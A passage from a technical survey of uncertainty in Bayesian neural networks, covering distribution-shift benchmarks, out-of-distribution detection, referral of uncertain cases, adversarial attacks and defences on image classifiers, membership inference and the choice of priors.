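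An input can have high density without being typical. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values. If these were independent standard Gaussians, the density would be highest where all of them are zero, about $10^{667}$ times as high as at an ordinary sample. Yet virtually no sample would come near that point, because the squares of 3,072 such values add up to about 3,072, give or take 80. A detector that flags only low densities would accept the all-zero input. The Mahalanobis detector would likewise accept an input at the exact centre of a class. Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported a practical case in 2019, in which generative models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

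### The large benchmarks of 2019 and 2023

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran the first large comparison under distribution shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They tested ordinary training, temperature scaling, dropout, mean-field variational inference, two methods restricted to the last layer, and ensembles of ten networks. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they corrupted the test images in 16 ways at five intensities, which gave 80 kinds of shifted data.

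Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the damage increased. Ensembles were the most accurate and, at high intensities, also the best calibrated. Temperature scaling had a low calibration error on mildly shifted pictures, but this grew considerably with the shift. Doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no benefit at medium or high intensities, so the ensembles' advantage did not come merely from having more weights. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the improvement that an ensemble of fifty did.

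Mean-field inference behaved differently on small images. On MNIST digits it was the least accurate method on clean data, but it had by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or shifted, because it was less often confidently wrong. Most of the methods gave confident answers to pictures of letters, even though no digit could be correct. Mean-field inference still did poorly overall in the 2019 study, and Seligmann and colleagues summarise it as the worst performer there.

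Seligmann and colleagues argued that artificially damaged data is a weak substitute for the shifts that deployed systems meet. They used six data sets from WILDS, a collection with naturally occurring shifts. The tasks included estimating poverty from satellite images, identifying animals in wildlife camera photos and classifying online comments. For five of the six, they fine-tuned a network already trained on a related task. They also reported calibration error with its sign, because a model that is 80% confident and 70% accurate misleads users more dangerously than one that is 70% confident and 80% accurate.

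Averaging several separately trained Gaussian approximations generally improved both accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, but it did not help when fine-tuning large language-processing networks. This may be because all members of a fine-tuned ensemble start from the same pre-trained weights, so they have less opportunity to diverge. On these networks, Bayes by Backprop on the last layer was much more accurate than the other methods, and SWAG was the best calibrated.

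They also tried Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, and found that much of the loss of accuracy on the new hospital came from batch normalisation rather than the unfamiliar images. Comparing Bayesian methods on that data set would mostly have shown how each method was affected by batch normalisation.

### Detection from small training sets

Averaging over hypotheses should matter most when many of them fit the data. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* by training on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits. They trained one network in the ordinary way and another of the same design with Bayes by Backprop, drawing 500 samples from the second for each prediction. The unfamiliar inputs were images of clothing, handwritten characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters and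 printed letters.

Each cell below gives the ordinary network first and the Bayesian one second. The detection scores are AUROCs averaged over the four unfamiliar data sets. The last column uses the nearest-neighbour distance plus a term that compares the closest class with the others.

| Training digits | Accuracy | Entropy | Nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbours with class term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
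| 500 | 84.2% / 92.6% | 0.468 / 0.858 | 0.860 / 0.846 | 0.849 / 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% / 95.2% | 0.733 / 0.918 | 0.854 / 0.865 | 0.870 / 0.938 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% / 97.9% | 0.794 / 0.956 | 0.922 / 0.925 | 0.940 / 0.964 |

The entropy of the Bayesian prediction detected unfamiliar inputs much better than the entropy of the ordinary one. Part of the gap at 500 digits may come from the Bayesian network having learned the task better. At 5,000 digits, though, the two networks were within a percentage point in accuracy, and the gap in AUROC was still 0.16. However, the nearest-neighbour column shows that with 500 digits, measuring distances in an ordinary network worked about as well as the entropy of 500 posterior samples and took only a single pass.

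On CIFAR-10 the advantage nearly vanished. Both networks started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on 5,000 pictures. Entropy had an average AUROC of 0.905 for the ordinary network and 0.912 for the Bayesian one. The highest raw class score gave 0.907 and 0.926. Mutual information, the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, reached only 0.687, and its score of 0.564 on pictures of textures was barely better than guessing. Raina and Schmah blame the prior, an independent Gaussian centred on the pre-trained weights. Their explanation is plausible, but the digit experiments, where mutual information worked well, also used a different network, different data and no pre-training.

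The digit networks were not trained to approximate the exact posterior either. Raina and Schmah multiplied the KL term by 0.1, which in the usual form of the objective has the same effect as counting every training picture ten times. They did not report results without this weighting.

### Referring the uncertain cases

In medical screening, the natural response to uncertainty is to refer the patient to a specialist. For example, a model might read 1,000 retinal photographs for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and get 850 right. If the 200 most uncertain photographs contain 90 of the 150 errors, referring them leaves 60 errors among 800, and accuracy on the automated cases rises from 85% to 92.5%. Referring 200 at random would leave it at 85%. The 7.5-point gain is the value of the uncertainty estimate, and it depends only on how well the estimate ranks errors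 as more uncertain than correct answers.

Angelos Filos and colleagues turned this into a benchmark for Bayesian methods in 2019. Seligmann and colleagues report that ensembles of dropout networks were more accurate on it than deep ensembles, but the benchmark contained no shifted data. In 2021, Neil Band and colleagues extended the idea with retinal photographs that differ from the training set. The extension matters because an unfamiliar camera at a new clinic may cause the system to make confident errors, which it never refers to specialists, or may make so many cases uncertain that the specialists cannot keep up.

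Wieczorek and colleagues measured the trade-off on other tasks, and at a strictness closer to what medicine requires. They asked what share of inputs a model can answer while keeping its error rate at or below 0.5%. Their main aim was to avoid repeated sampling. Networks trained with IVON have a mean and a variance for every weight, and the cheapest prediction uses only the means. Sampling uses the variances but needs a full pass for each sample. *Variance propagation* makes one pass in which every layer computes the mean and variance of its output. If a weight $w$ and its input $x$ are independent, with means $\mu$ and variances $v$, then

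$$\mu_{wx}=\mu_w\mu_x,\qquad v_{wx}=(v_w+\mu_w^2)\,v_x+v_w\,\mu_x^2.$$

A weight with mean 2 and variance 0.1 that multiplies an input with mean 3 and variance 0.5 gives an output with mean 6 and variance 2.95.

Earlier methods for large networks approximated each nonlinear unit by a straight line. For a ReLU unit whose input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this gives an average output of 0, but the true average is 0.40. The new method computes such averages exactly for Gaussian inputs and uses a similar rule for the layers that normalise activations. It also multiplies the variances at key layers by factors fitted on held-out data, because errors accumulate with depth. The whole calculation takes two to three times as long as an ordinary prediction.

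The table gives the share of inputs that each method could answer at an error rate of 0.5%. VQAv2 contains questions about photographs, and NLVR2 contains true-or-false statements about pairs of photographs.

| Network and task | Means only | Means with temperature scaling | Four samples | Variance propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 7.1% | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 39.2% | 37.4% | 44.9% | 45.1% |
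| BEiT-3, VQAv2 | 13.8% | 13.8% | 15.6% | 17.3% |
| BEiT-3, NLVR2 | 8.5% | 8.5% | 14.0% | 14.6% |
| ViLT, VQAv2 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 10.5% | 10.8% |

The variances clearly help on most tasks. With ViLT, they raised the share of questions the network could safely answer from one in forty to one in nine. On ImageNet, however, temperature scaling did almost as well with no extra computation, and on NLVR2 the standard errors of about 2.6 points make the lead over four samples meaningless. At an error limit of 0.5%, the networks still had to abstain on more than half of the inputs in every task. All the test inputs resembled the training data, and Wieczorek and colleagues leave the detection of unfamiliar inputs to future work.

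### Rankings that reverse

The benchmarks of 2019 and 2023 used thousands of training examples or more. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the benchmarks' conclusions hold with 30 to 500 examples. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression tasks, including predicting the strength of concrete and the drag on a yacht's hull. For every method and training size, they drew 50 random training sets and trained a new network on each. They scored the predictions using the continuous ranked probability score, which compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value.

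They then fitted a statistical model to the scores and computed the probability that one method is better than another on average. The table shows the probability that Monte Carlo dropout is better than deep ensembles, so a value near 0 favours ensembles.

| Task | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
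| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht drag | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

Zhan and colleagues present this as evidence that scores are unreliable when data are scarce. That explanation fits the concrete task, where even 200 examples did not settle the comparison. On the robot arm and yacht tasks, the evidence is close to conclusive, but it favors a different method on each. Because the better method depends on the task, more repetitions would not produce a general winner.

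Because of noise, a single experiment can rank two methods wrongly. On the synthetic task with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better than ensembles on average, scoring 0.192 against 0.206 (lower is better), but it would have beaten them in only 72% of single new experiments. Most papers train on one fixed data set, so some published rankings at this scale are probably due to chance. The study covers small networks and familiar inputs, so it does not show that rankings of large image classifiers are equally unreliable.

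### The choice of test data

Detection benchmarks are also arbitrary in that the experimenters decide what counts as unfamiliar. In the experiment with 500 digits, nearest neighbours in an ordinary network would have won if the benchmark had contained only printed letters, with an AUROC of 0.904 against 0.861 for the best Bayesian score. With only Japanese characters, the same detector would have scored 0.771, against 0.883 for the best Bayesian score. Averaging over four data sets hides this problem but does not remove it, because the experimenters also chose those four. A hospital could not use results on any of them to predict how a detector would respond to a fault in its own scanner.

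A high score is also weak evidence that the approximate posterior is accurate. The nearest-neighbour detector has no posterior and still does well. Every variance can be wrong by the same factor without changing the AUROC, as in Young's result on ensembles. A close approximation can also score badly, as HMC did on house numbers. Checking a posterior requires a reference to compare it with, and benchmarks of large networks don't have one.

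### Do approximations succeed by missing the posterior?

Izmailov and colleagues suggest that success on corrupted images may be a sign of a poor approximation. Their low-temperature results on noisy digits support this, and so does the two-pixel example. In that example, the mean-field approximation adds a seventh as much noise as the exact posterior, but only because it misrepresents the correlation between the weights.

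Other evidence does not fit a general rule that models are more robust the further they are from the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues compared several approximations with the same HMC samples and found that modern Gaussian methods came closer to them than deep ensembles did. Ensembles of those Gaussians came closer still. Ensembling also generally increased accuracy on the natural shifts in WILDS, where the rule would predict a decrease. The test is imperfect because Seligmann and colleagues measured closeness on CIFAR-10 and robustness on other data with other networks.

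The effect of a departure from the posterior also depends on the task. In the two-pixel example, ignoring sensor noise keeps the classification correct, but when the picture shows something new, the mean-field version suppresses most of the disagreement that could have triggered abstention. The explanation is therefore reasonably well supported for accuracy on corrupted pictures, but it gives no reason to expect that a poor approximation will detect new kinds of input well. A direct test would measure closeness to the posterior and performance under natural shift on the same networks, but the available HMC samples come from much smaller networks than the ones in those benchmarks.

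## Inputs chosen by an attacker

Fog, blur and a new hospital's scanner alter pictures without regard to the model that will classify them. An attacker chooses the alteration to suit the model. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to make errors smaller. The usual attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to make errors larger:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

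Here $L$ is the loss for picture $x$ with label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this step once. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each, moves any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back to that limit.

An attacker can greatly change a model's output with small changes to the input by choosing them so that their effects add up. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels of a digit image, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each pixel by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the score by 3.9, while random changes of the same size typically move it by about 0.14. A model that performs well on noisy inputs may therefore still fail under attack.

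There are two reasons to expect a Bayesian neural network to do better. An alteration tuned to one set of weights may not produce wrong predictions from other sets that fit the training data equally well. The altered picture may also be unlike the training data, in which case the predictions from different sets of weights would differ and the system would abstain. But the attacker can look for an alteration that produces wrong predictions from most of the sets at once.

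### A proof that ideal models have no adversarial examples

In *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) turned the argument about abstention into a theorem. They call an input adversarial if it lies far from the training data and the model classifies it confidently, or if it is a slightly altered copy of a confidently classified input and the model confidently gives it a different label. With two classes, a prediction is confident if the probability of class 1 is above $1-\gamma$ or below $\gamma$, and they suggest $\gamma=0.1$. An input that gets a wrong label at 60% confidence is not adversarial under this definition, because the system could abstain.

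The theorem has two conditions. The model must share every invariance of the data, meaning its prediction must not change under any transformation that preserves the correct label, such as shifting a digit sideways. It must also be uncertain about every input that is not close to a training example or a transformed copy of one.

1. Add every transformed copy of every training example to the training set. This happens only in the proof, not in training. An ideal model assigns probability 1 to the correct label of each point in this enlarged set.
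2. The model's output changes continuously with the input. Each point is therefore the centre of a small ball within which the probability of its label stays above 0.9.
3. Outside all the balls, the second condition requires the mutual information to exceed 0.469 bits, which is the entropy of a 90–10 prediction. Total entropy is never smaller than mutual information, so the predicted probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9.
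4. Every possible input is either inside a ball, where the model gives it the label of a nearby example, or outside, where the model is not confident. Neither kind is adversarial.

Gal and Smith illustrate the conditions with a data set that Justin Gilmer and colleagues built in 2018. Its points lie on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. An ordinary network trained on 50 million random points still misclassified some points exactly on a sphere. Because the correct answer depends only on the distance from the centre, a model unaffected by rotation needs just one training point from each sphere. The table gives Gal and Smith's analysis of four ideal cases.

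| Model | On the spheres | Away from the spheres |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | may be confidently wrong | may be confident |
| Ordinary network, unaffected by rotation | correct everywhere | may be confident |
| Bayesian network | correct near training points, otherwise unsure | unsure |
| Bayesian network, unaffected by rotation | correct everywhere | unsure |

The third model has no adversarial examples, but it abstains on almost every legitimate input. The first condition is there to prevent this.

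### How much the conditions assume

The first condition is hard even to check, because nobody can list every transformation that leaves the content of a photograph unchanged. The second nearly assumes the conclusion, since it requires the model to be unsure wherever a confident mistake could occur. The earlier results on infinitely wide networks showed that Bayes' rule does not guarantee this uncertainty.

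The theorem also gives no radius for the balls. If the predicted probability can fall by up to 2 per unit of distance, a ball is guaranteed a radius of only 0.05. A standard attack on digit images changes each of the 784 pixels by up to 0.3, which can move the image a distance of 8.4. Most attacked images would then lie outside the balls, where only the model's uncertainty would protect it.

That uncertainty cannot depend on pixel distance alone, which was already a poor guide to unfamiliar digits. The model must have low uncertainty about a new photograph of a cat, even though most of its pixels differ from those of every training photograph, and high uncertainty about an attacked copy of a training photograph, even though the attack may change each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range.

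Gal and Smith say that they have not proved that an ideal Bayesian network exists. They note that their argument also applies to some non-Bayesian models, including a nearest-neighbour classifier that abstains when the closest example is too far away.

One experiment tested how close a real network comes to the ideal, using 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 generated from a model with a known density. The epistemic uncertainty of a network sampled with HMC rose as the density of the images fell. The experiment then compared the effect of an iterative gradient attack with that of random noise of the same size.

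| Labels changed | HMC, attack | HMC, noise | Ordinary network, attack | Ordinary network, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum change of 0.1 | 14% | 10% | 52% | 3% |
| Maximum change of 0.2 | 32% | 23% | 97% | 3% |

The attack harmed the HMC network only slightly more than noise did, though noise harmed that network more than it harmed the ordinary one. However, each step of the attack used the gradient of a single posterior sample, while the network's prediction was an average over samples. Later work found that attacks of this kind can make a network appear much more robust than it is.

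Dropout performed worse than HMC. Gal and Smith found "holes" far from the training data where dropout networks were certain and HMC was not, and used them to find meaningless images that a dropout network classified confidently. Averaging several dropout networks filled some of the holes. In a test on photographs of cats and dogs, averaging raised the AUROC for detecting attacked images from 0.63 to 0.77.

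### Gradients that vanish

Ginevra Carbone and colleagues (2020) offered a different theoretical reason for robustness. According to the summary in *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), the gradients an attacker needs vanish on the data manifold (the set of realistic inputs) in the limit of infinite data. Averaging over hypotheses can produce a zero gradient even when no single hypothesis has one. If one hypothesis's score rises by 3 per unit of change in a pixel and another's falls by 3, their average does not change, so the attacker has no direction to follow.

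A harmful picture can exist near one where the gradient is zero. The zero gradient only means that the first small step gives no information, and an attacker can start from a slightly different point or use a method that needs no gradient. The limit also does not specify how much data would be enough. Feng and colleagues accept the theory as correct but say it does not seem to explain the robustness that Carbone and colleagues reported in their experiments.

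### Detectors that failed

Feng and colleagues trace the experimental claims to 2017, when Reuben Feinman and colleagues proposed detecting adversarial examples by the uncertainty of dropout networks. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated that detector the same year, along with most other detectors of the time. Gal and Smith still cite Carlini and Wagner's paper as part of their evidence that dropout is effective against attacks. For a defender who faces a determined attacker, whether a detector can be defeated matters more than whether it is harder to defeat than its rivals.

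In 2017, Ambrish Rawat and colleagues also reported good detection with four Bayesian methods, but they tested only the one-step attack on handwritten digits. In 2018, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier. Feng and colleagues credit them with being the first to show that Bayesian detection is vulnerable, although not for neural networks.

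### Four inference methods under attack

Feng and colleagues tested HMC, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, which fits the approximation by comparing the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. They tested all four methods with a small convolutional network on MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing. On CIFAR-10 they used a ResNet-18 and left out HMC, which required too much computation at that size. The attacker knew the whole model and could draw samples from its posterior. Each of the PGD attack's 40 steps averaged the predictions of ten samples and followed the gradient of the loss for that average.

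The table gives accuracy for the small network. The maximum change per pixel was 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for clothing, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Digits, clean | Digits, FGSM | Digits, PGD | Clothing, clean | Clothing, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Mean-field | 99.2% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
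| Function-space | 99.3% | 41.9% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| Ordinary network | 99.3% | 37.2% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Every method's accuracy fell below the 10% expected from random guessing, and the ordinary network did slightly better than all four Bayesian ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from about 94% to between 4% and 5% for both Bayesian and ordinary networks. The Bayesian networks showed no significant advantage under smaller alterations either.

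A low accuracy would matter less if the system abstained on the attacked pictures. Feng and colleagues therefore mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and ranked them by total entropy. They rejected from 0% to 99% of the pictures, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the accuracy on the rest across these rejection rates. Random rejection scores 50%. The worst and best possible scores are about 15% and 85%, allowing for the shrinking number of remaining pictures. Feng and colleagues give 12.5% and 87.5%, which would be correct only if accuracy changed linearly as rejections increased.

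For this test they added a two-stage attack, PGD+, which first searches for an altered input that the model gets wrong and then lowers the model's uncertainty. The next table gives the average selective accuracy under PGD+. Its last two columns cover a separate test, in which half the pictures came from an unfamiliar data set and the attacker altered only those, to make the model more certain about them.

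| Method | Attacked digits | Attacked clothing | Digits with unfamiliar pictures, before and after attack | Clothing with unfamiliar pictures, before and after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 60% | 41% | 84% / 47% | 78% / 45% |
| Dropout | 27% | 29% | 84% / 20% | 77% / 21% |
| Mean-field | 20% | 25% | 84% / 18% | 75% / 17% |
| Function-space | 18% | 24% | 84% / 15% | 77% / 15% |

The three methods that need less computation than HMC rejected clean pictures before attacked ones. On clothing, dropout and mean-field inference did so even under plain PGD, which does not target uncertainty. HMC did much better. On digits it was still better than random rejection, although Feng and colleagues write that all methods failed.

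The HMC results are also the least certain. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues report that they trained on 10,000 digits and drew 200 samples, half of which they discarded, using 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.001 for each sample. The total was 4,000 steps, compared with about 20 million per chain in the experiment by Izmailov and colleagues, and such short paths would explore little of the posterior. The appendix also gives an accuracy of about 96%, which does not match the 99.3% in the main results, so the main runs may have used other settings. The experiment is good evidence against HMC as a practical defence but weaker evidence about the exact posterior.

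### Errors that made models look robust

These results contradicted several published ones, so Feng and colleagues examined the code of four earlier papers. In all four, the code applied the softmax function twice. Bayesian networks average probabilities, but standard attack software is designed for raw scores and applies softmax to whatever it receives. With two classes, a second softmax turns probabilities of 99% and 1% into 73% and 27%. The attack then uses the gradient of this flattened prediction, which makes it much weaker.

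Carbone and colleagues, and a 2022 follow-up by Luca Bortolussi and colleagues, had also averaged the gradients of separate samples instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction. An attacker who does this is trying to maximise the average loss, and can end up choosing an alteration that leaves the answer correct over one that changes it. Suppose there are two classes, and three hypotheses each give the correct label a probability of 0.9. One alteration lowers one of these probabilities to 0.0001 and leaves the other two unchanged, while another lowers all three to 0.4. The first produces a larger average loss (3.1 against 0.9), but the averaged probability is still 0.6, so the answer stays correct. The second lowers the averaged probability to 0.4, which changes the answer.

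The networks' raw scores were also so large that many gradients came out as exactly zero. After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues got very different accuracies on MNIST.

| Method and attack | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Mean-field, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Mean-field, PGD | 93.8% | 0.1% |

Another of the four papers, a dropout study that Smith and Gal published in 2018 separately from their theorem, reported that epistemic uncertainty helped to detect attacked photographs of cats and dogs. Its code clipped noisy comparison images to values between 0 and 1, although pixels ranged up to 255. This made those images nearly identical and the model misleadingly certain about them. The code also left batch normalisation in training mode, so the statistics of each group of images could reveal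 which group it was. After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, detection was no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty.

The last paper, by Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), proposed an extra training penalty to make Bayesian networks robust. The paper tested this with an attack that targeted one randomly chosen sample and used a step size far larger than the permitted change. Correcting both problems lowered the network's accuracy under PGD from 11.4% to 4.2% at a maximum change of 0.16.

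### Forcing the wrong inputs to be rejected

The test with unfamiliar pictures shows that an attacker can also change which inputs a model refers for human review. Suppose a clinic receives 500 pictures that its model can read and 500 that it cannot, and has enough specialists to review half of them. Without an attack, the model refers mostly the unreadable ones. If an attacker alters only the unreadable pictures, so that the model becomes very certain about them, the readable pictures become the most uncertain. The specialists then review the 500 readable pictures, and the model answers the other 500 without review.

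This reversal depends on the clinic rejecting a fixed share of its cases. Under Chow's fixed threshold, the model would still answer the readable pictures, because the attack does not change their probabilities. The attack would cause confident answers to unreadable pictures, but not extra referrals.

An attacker can also force abstention directly by raising the model's uncertainty about ordinary inputs. Feng and colleagues did not try this, but they cite a 2021 attack by Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv that works on ordinary and dropout networks. It makes the model less certain about pictures it classifies correctly and more certain about those it gets wrong. The attacker must know the correct labels, which may be hard to obtain. Raising uncertainty alone could overwhelm the specialists, even if every automated answer remained correct.

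### Why the theorem and the tests are compatible

The detection figures are relevant to Gal and Smith's theorem, but the accuracy figures alone are not, because a wrong answer given with low confidence is not adversarial by their definition. On digits, the dropout network was generally more certain about attacked images than about clean ones, although the theorem's second condition requires it to be uncertain about attacked images. The theorem therefore does not apply to the networks that Feng and colleagues tested, so their results cannot refute it.

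The disagreement between the two HMC experiments is harder to settle. Gal and Smith used three digits from a simple synthetic source and attacked one sample at a time, while Feng and colleagues used real images and attacked the average. Both differences would make Feng and colleagues' attack more successful. Gal and Smith concluded that the field needs better inference, and HMC's lead in the detection tests partly supports this. But, as with the house numbers, better inference cannot add uncertainty that the exact posterior lacks.

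### Putting the attacker into the model

Adversarial training, the most established defence, alters each training example to cause a misclassification and trains the network to classify the altered copy correctly. It does not rely on uncertainty. Feng and colleagues write that only this approach has remained empirically robust through years of testing at the standard attack strengths.

Several groups have combined adversarial training with Bayesian networks. Xuanqing Liu and colleagues did so in 2018, but a year later Roland Zimmermann found that their method was considerably less robust when the attack took the random weights into account. Bao Gia Doan and colleagues (2022) observed that such training can collapse the posterior onto a single solution, and added a term to the training objective to prevent this. Feng and colleagues object that these methods replace the training data with altered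 copies, so the result no longer approximates the posterior given the original data.

One defence is to include the attack in the probabilistic model. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that most defences treat the problem as a game in which each side knows the other's aims and costs, although real attackers hide theirs. In their example, spammers raise the share of spam that a filter misses from 19% to 50% by adding one word that is common in legitimate messages. The filter's owner cannot know which word a spammer will choose, but can assign a probability to each option.

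Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, developed this into a general method. They describe the attacker by a distribution $p(x'\mid x,w)$, the probability that the attacker changes clean input $x$ into $x'$ when the model has weights $w$. One defence calculates how likely each possible clean input is, given $x'$. If the only candidates are a cat picture and a dog picture that are equally common, and the attacker would turn them into the observed picture with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, the clean input was the cat with a probability of 75%. The defence then averages the model's predictions over the possible clean inputs, weighted by these probabilities.

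The other defence changes the posterior during training:

$$p_R(w\mid\mathcal{D})\propto p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x_i'\mid x_i,w}\big[p(y_i\mid x_i',w)\big]$$

Suppose the attacker alters half of all inputs. If a hypothesis gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a clean picture and 0.01 on its altered copy, that example multiplies the hypothesis's likelihood by the average, 0.50. For a more robust hypothesis, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, the factor is 0.85. Ten such examples favour the robust hypothesis by about 200 to 1. In practice, Arce and colleagues average the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which is easier to compute but gives only a generalised form of the posterior.

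Adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker always makes the worst possible change, the prior is flat and a single best set of weights replaces the posterior. Randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input, is the special case of the first defence in which the weights are fixed, every clean input is equally likely beforehand and the attacker only adds Gaussian noise.

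Arce and colleagues tested these defences on MNIST. The attacker could move an image by a total distance of up to 2, compared with up to 8.4 in the tests by Feng and colleagues. The last two columns give the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better probabilities. A model that assigned 10% to every digit would score 2.30.

| Defence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD | Log-likelihood score, clean | Log-likelihood score, PGD |
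|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 6% | 0.12 | 16.33 |
| Adversarial training, one step | 87% | 14% | 2.82 | 14.90 |
| Training on a randomised one-step attack | 96% | 67% | 0.37 | 3.56 |
| Training on a mixture of attacks | 97% | 70% | 0.22 | 2.88 |
| Training on a learned attacker | 96% | 60% | 0.38 | 4.64 |
| Inferring the clean input | 89% | 81% | 3.46 | 4.10 |

Modelling uncertainty about the attacker clearly helped in these tests. The learned attacker is the most interesting case, because a neural network generated the alterations without a fixed attack method and the defence still helped against PGD. However, the comparison with adversarial training favours the new methods, because the baseline trained on one-step attacks, whereas Rios Insua and colleagues describe the standard form as training on PGD.

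The probabilities are a bigger concern for abstention. Under PGD, every defence scored worse than a model that assigned 10% to every digit, so many of the remaining errors were very confident. Inferring the clean input gave the best accuracy under attack, but its probabilities scored worse than uniform guesses even on clean images. It also requires the system to store the training inputs and calculate how likely the attacker was to turn each one into the observed input. The defences' designers ran these tests themselves, and several earlier defences looked strong until other researchers attacked them.

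### Uncertainty that reveals the training data

A *membership inference* attack tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training set. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, learns how its outputs differ between records it was and was not trained on, and looks for the same difference in the target model's outputs. That difference may be easier to find if the target model's uncertainty is low on familiar inputs and high on others.

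Galinkin (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, compared ordinary networks with dropout-based Bayesian ones of the same design.

| Network and data | Correct membership guesses, ordinary | Correct membership guesses, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| ResNet-18, MNIST | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 58.9% | 66.9% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 77.2% |

The Bayesian network leaked more in all four pairs, though the difference for LeNet-5 on digits was less than a percentage point. Galinkin also tried two adversarial attacks that use only a model's inputs and outputs. These attacks succeeded slightly less often against the Bayesian network in seven of eight comparisons, and Galinkin judged the two kinds of network about equally vulnerable.

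Galinkin concludes that a system probably cannot offer both good uncertainty estimates and privacy. Four pairs of networks without error bars are too little evidence for that, especially as the study covers only dropout. Galinkin suggests a possible remedy but did not test it: returning only the most likely label and its probability. A user could still apply Chow's rule, but that probability may be higher for pictures in the training set.

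## Turning common sense into a prior

Modelling the attacker gives a network knowledge that its training data lack. People bring far more knowledge of this kind to what they see. A driver who has never seen a sticker on a stop sign still recognises the sign. If $f$ is the function that maps pictures to labels, the driver knows that

$$f(x)=f(s(x))$$

for every picture $x$ of a stop sign and every alteration $s$ that adds a small sticker. A prior could in principle hold this knowledge, by giving little or no probability to functions that break the equation. But the usual prior of a Bayesian neural network is an independent Gaussian with mean zero for each weight, and the designer can adjust only its variance. No choice of variance expresses anything about stickers.

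### What a Gaussian over the weights implies

In a linear regression for house prices, the coefficient of floor area is the price of an extra square metre, and an estate agent could give a plausible range for it. A weight in a neural network has no such meaning, because its effect depends on all the weights before and after it. Reordering a layer's units along with their connections changes what each weight does but not the function the network computes, and a layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ orderings.

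The Gaussian prior still affects which functions the network favours, although nobody chose those effects. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) points out that a network wide enough to behave like a Gaussian process no longer learns its own layered features, which are the main reason for using a deep network. David MacKay called Gaussian processes "simple smoothing devices".

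Depth also affects the prior. For two inputs of equal length at right angles to each other, the outputs of an untrained, infinitely wide ReLU network without offsets have a correlation of 0.32 with one hidden layer, 0.60 with three, 0.87 with ten and about 0.95 with twenty. The prior of a deep network of this kind therefore favours nearly the same output for unrelated inputs. *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (Treven, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency, noting that functions drawn from standard weight priors tend to form straight horizontal lines.

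### Can such a prior produce useful doubt?

Gelada and Buckman argued in a blog post that there is no reason to expect good uncertainty estimates from Bayesian neural networks until someone shows that their priors are good. They start from a 2017 finding by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues that ordinary networks can fit deliberately corrupted training labels. Suppose a network has learned 10,000 correctly labelled pictures. For any new picture and any of ten labels, some setting of the weights fits all 10,000 pictures and gives the new one that label. All ten settings have the same likelihood. If the prior also gives them similar probabilities, the posterior does too, and each label keeps a probability of about 10%, even with a million training pictures.

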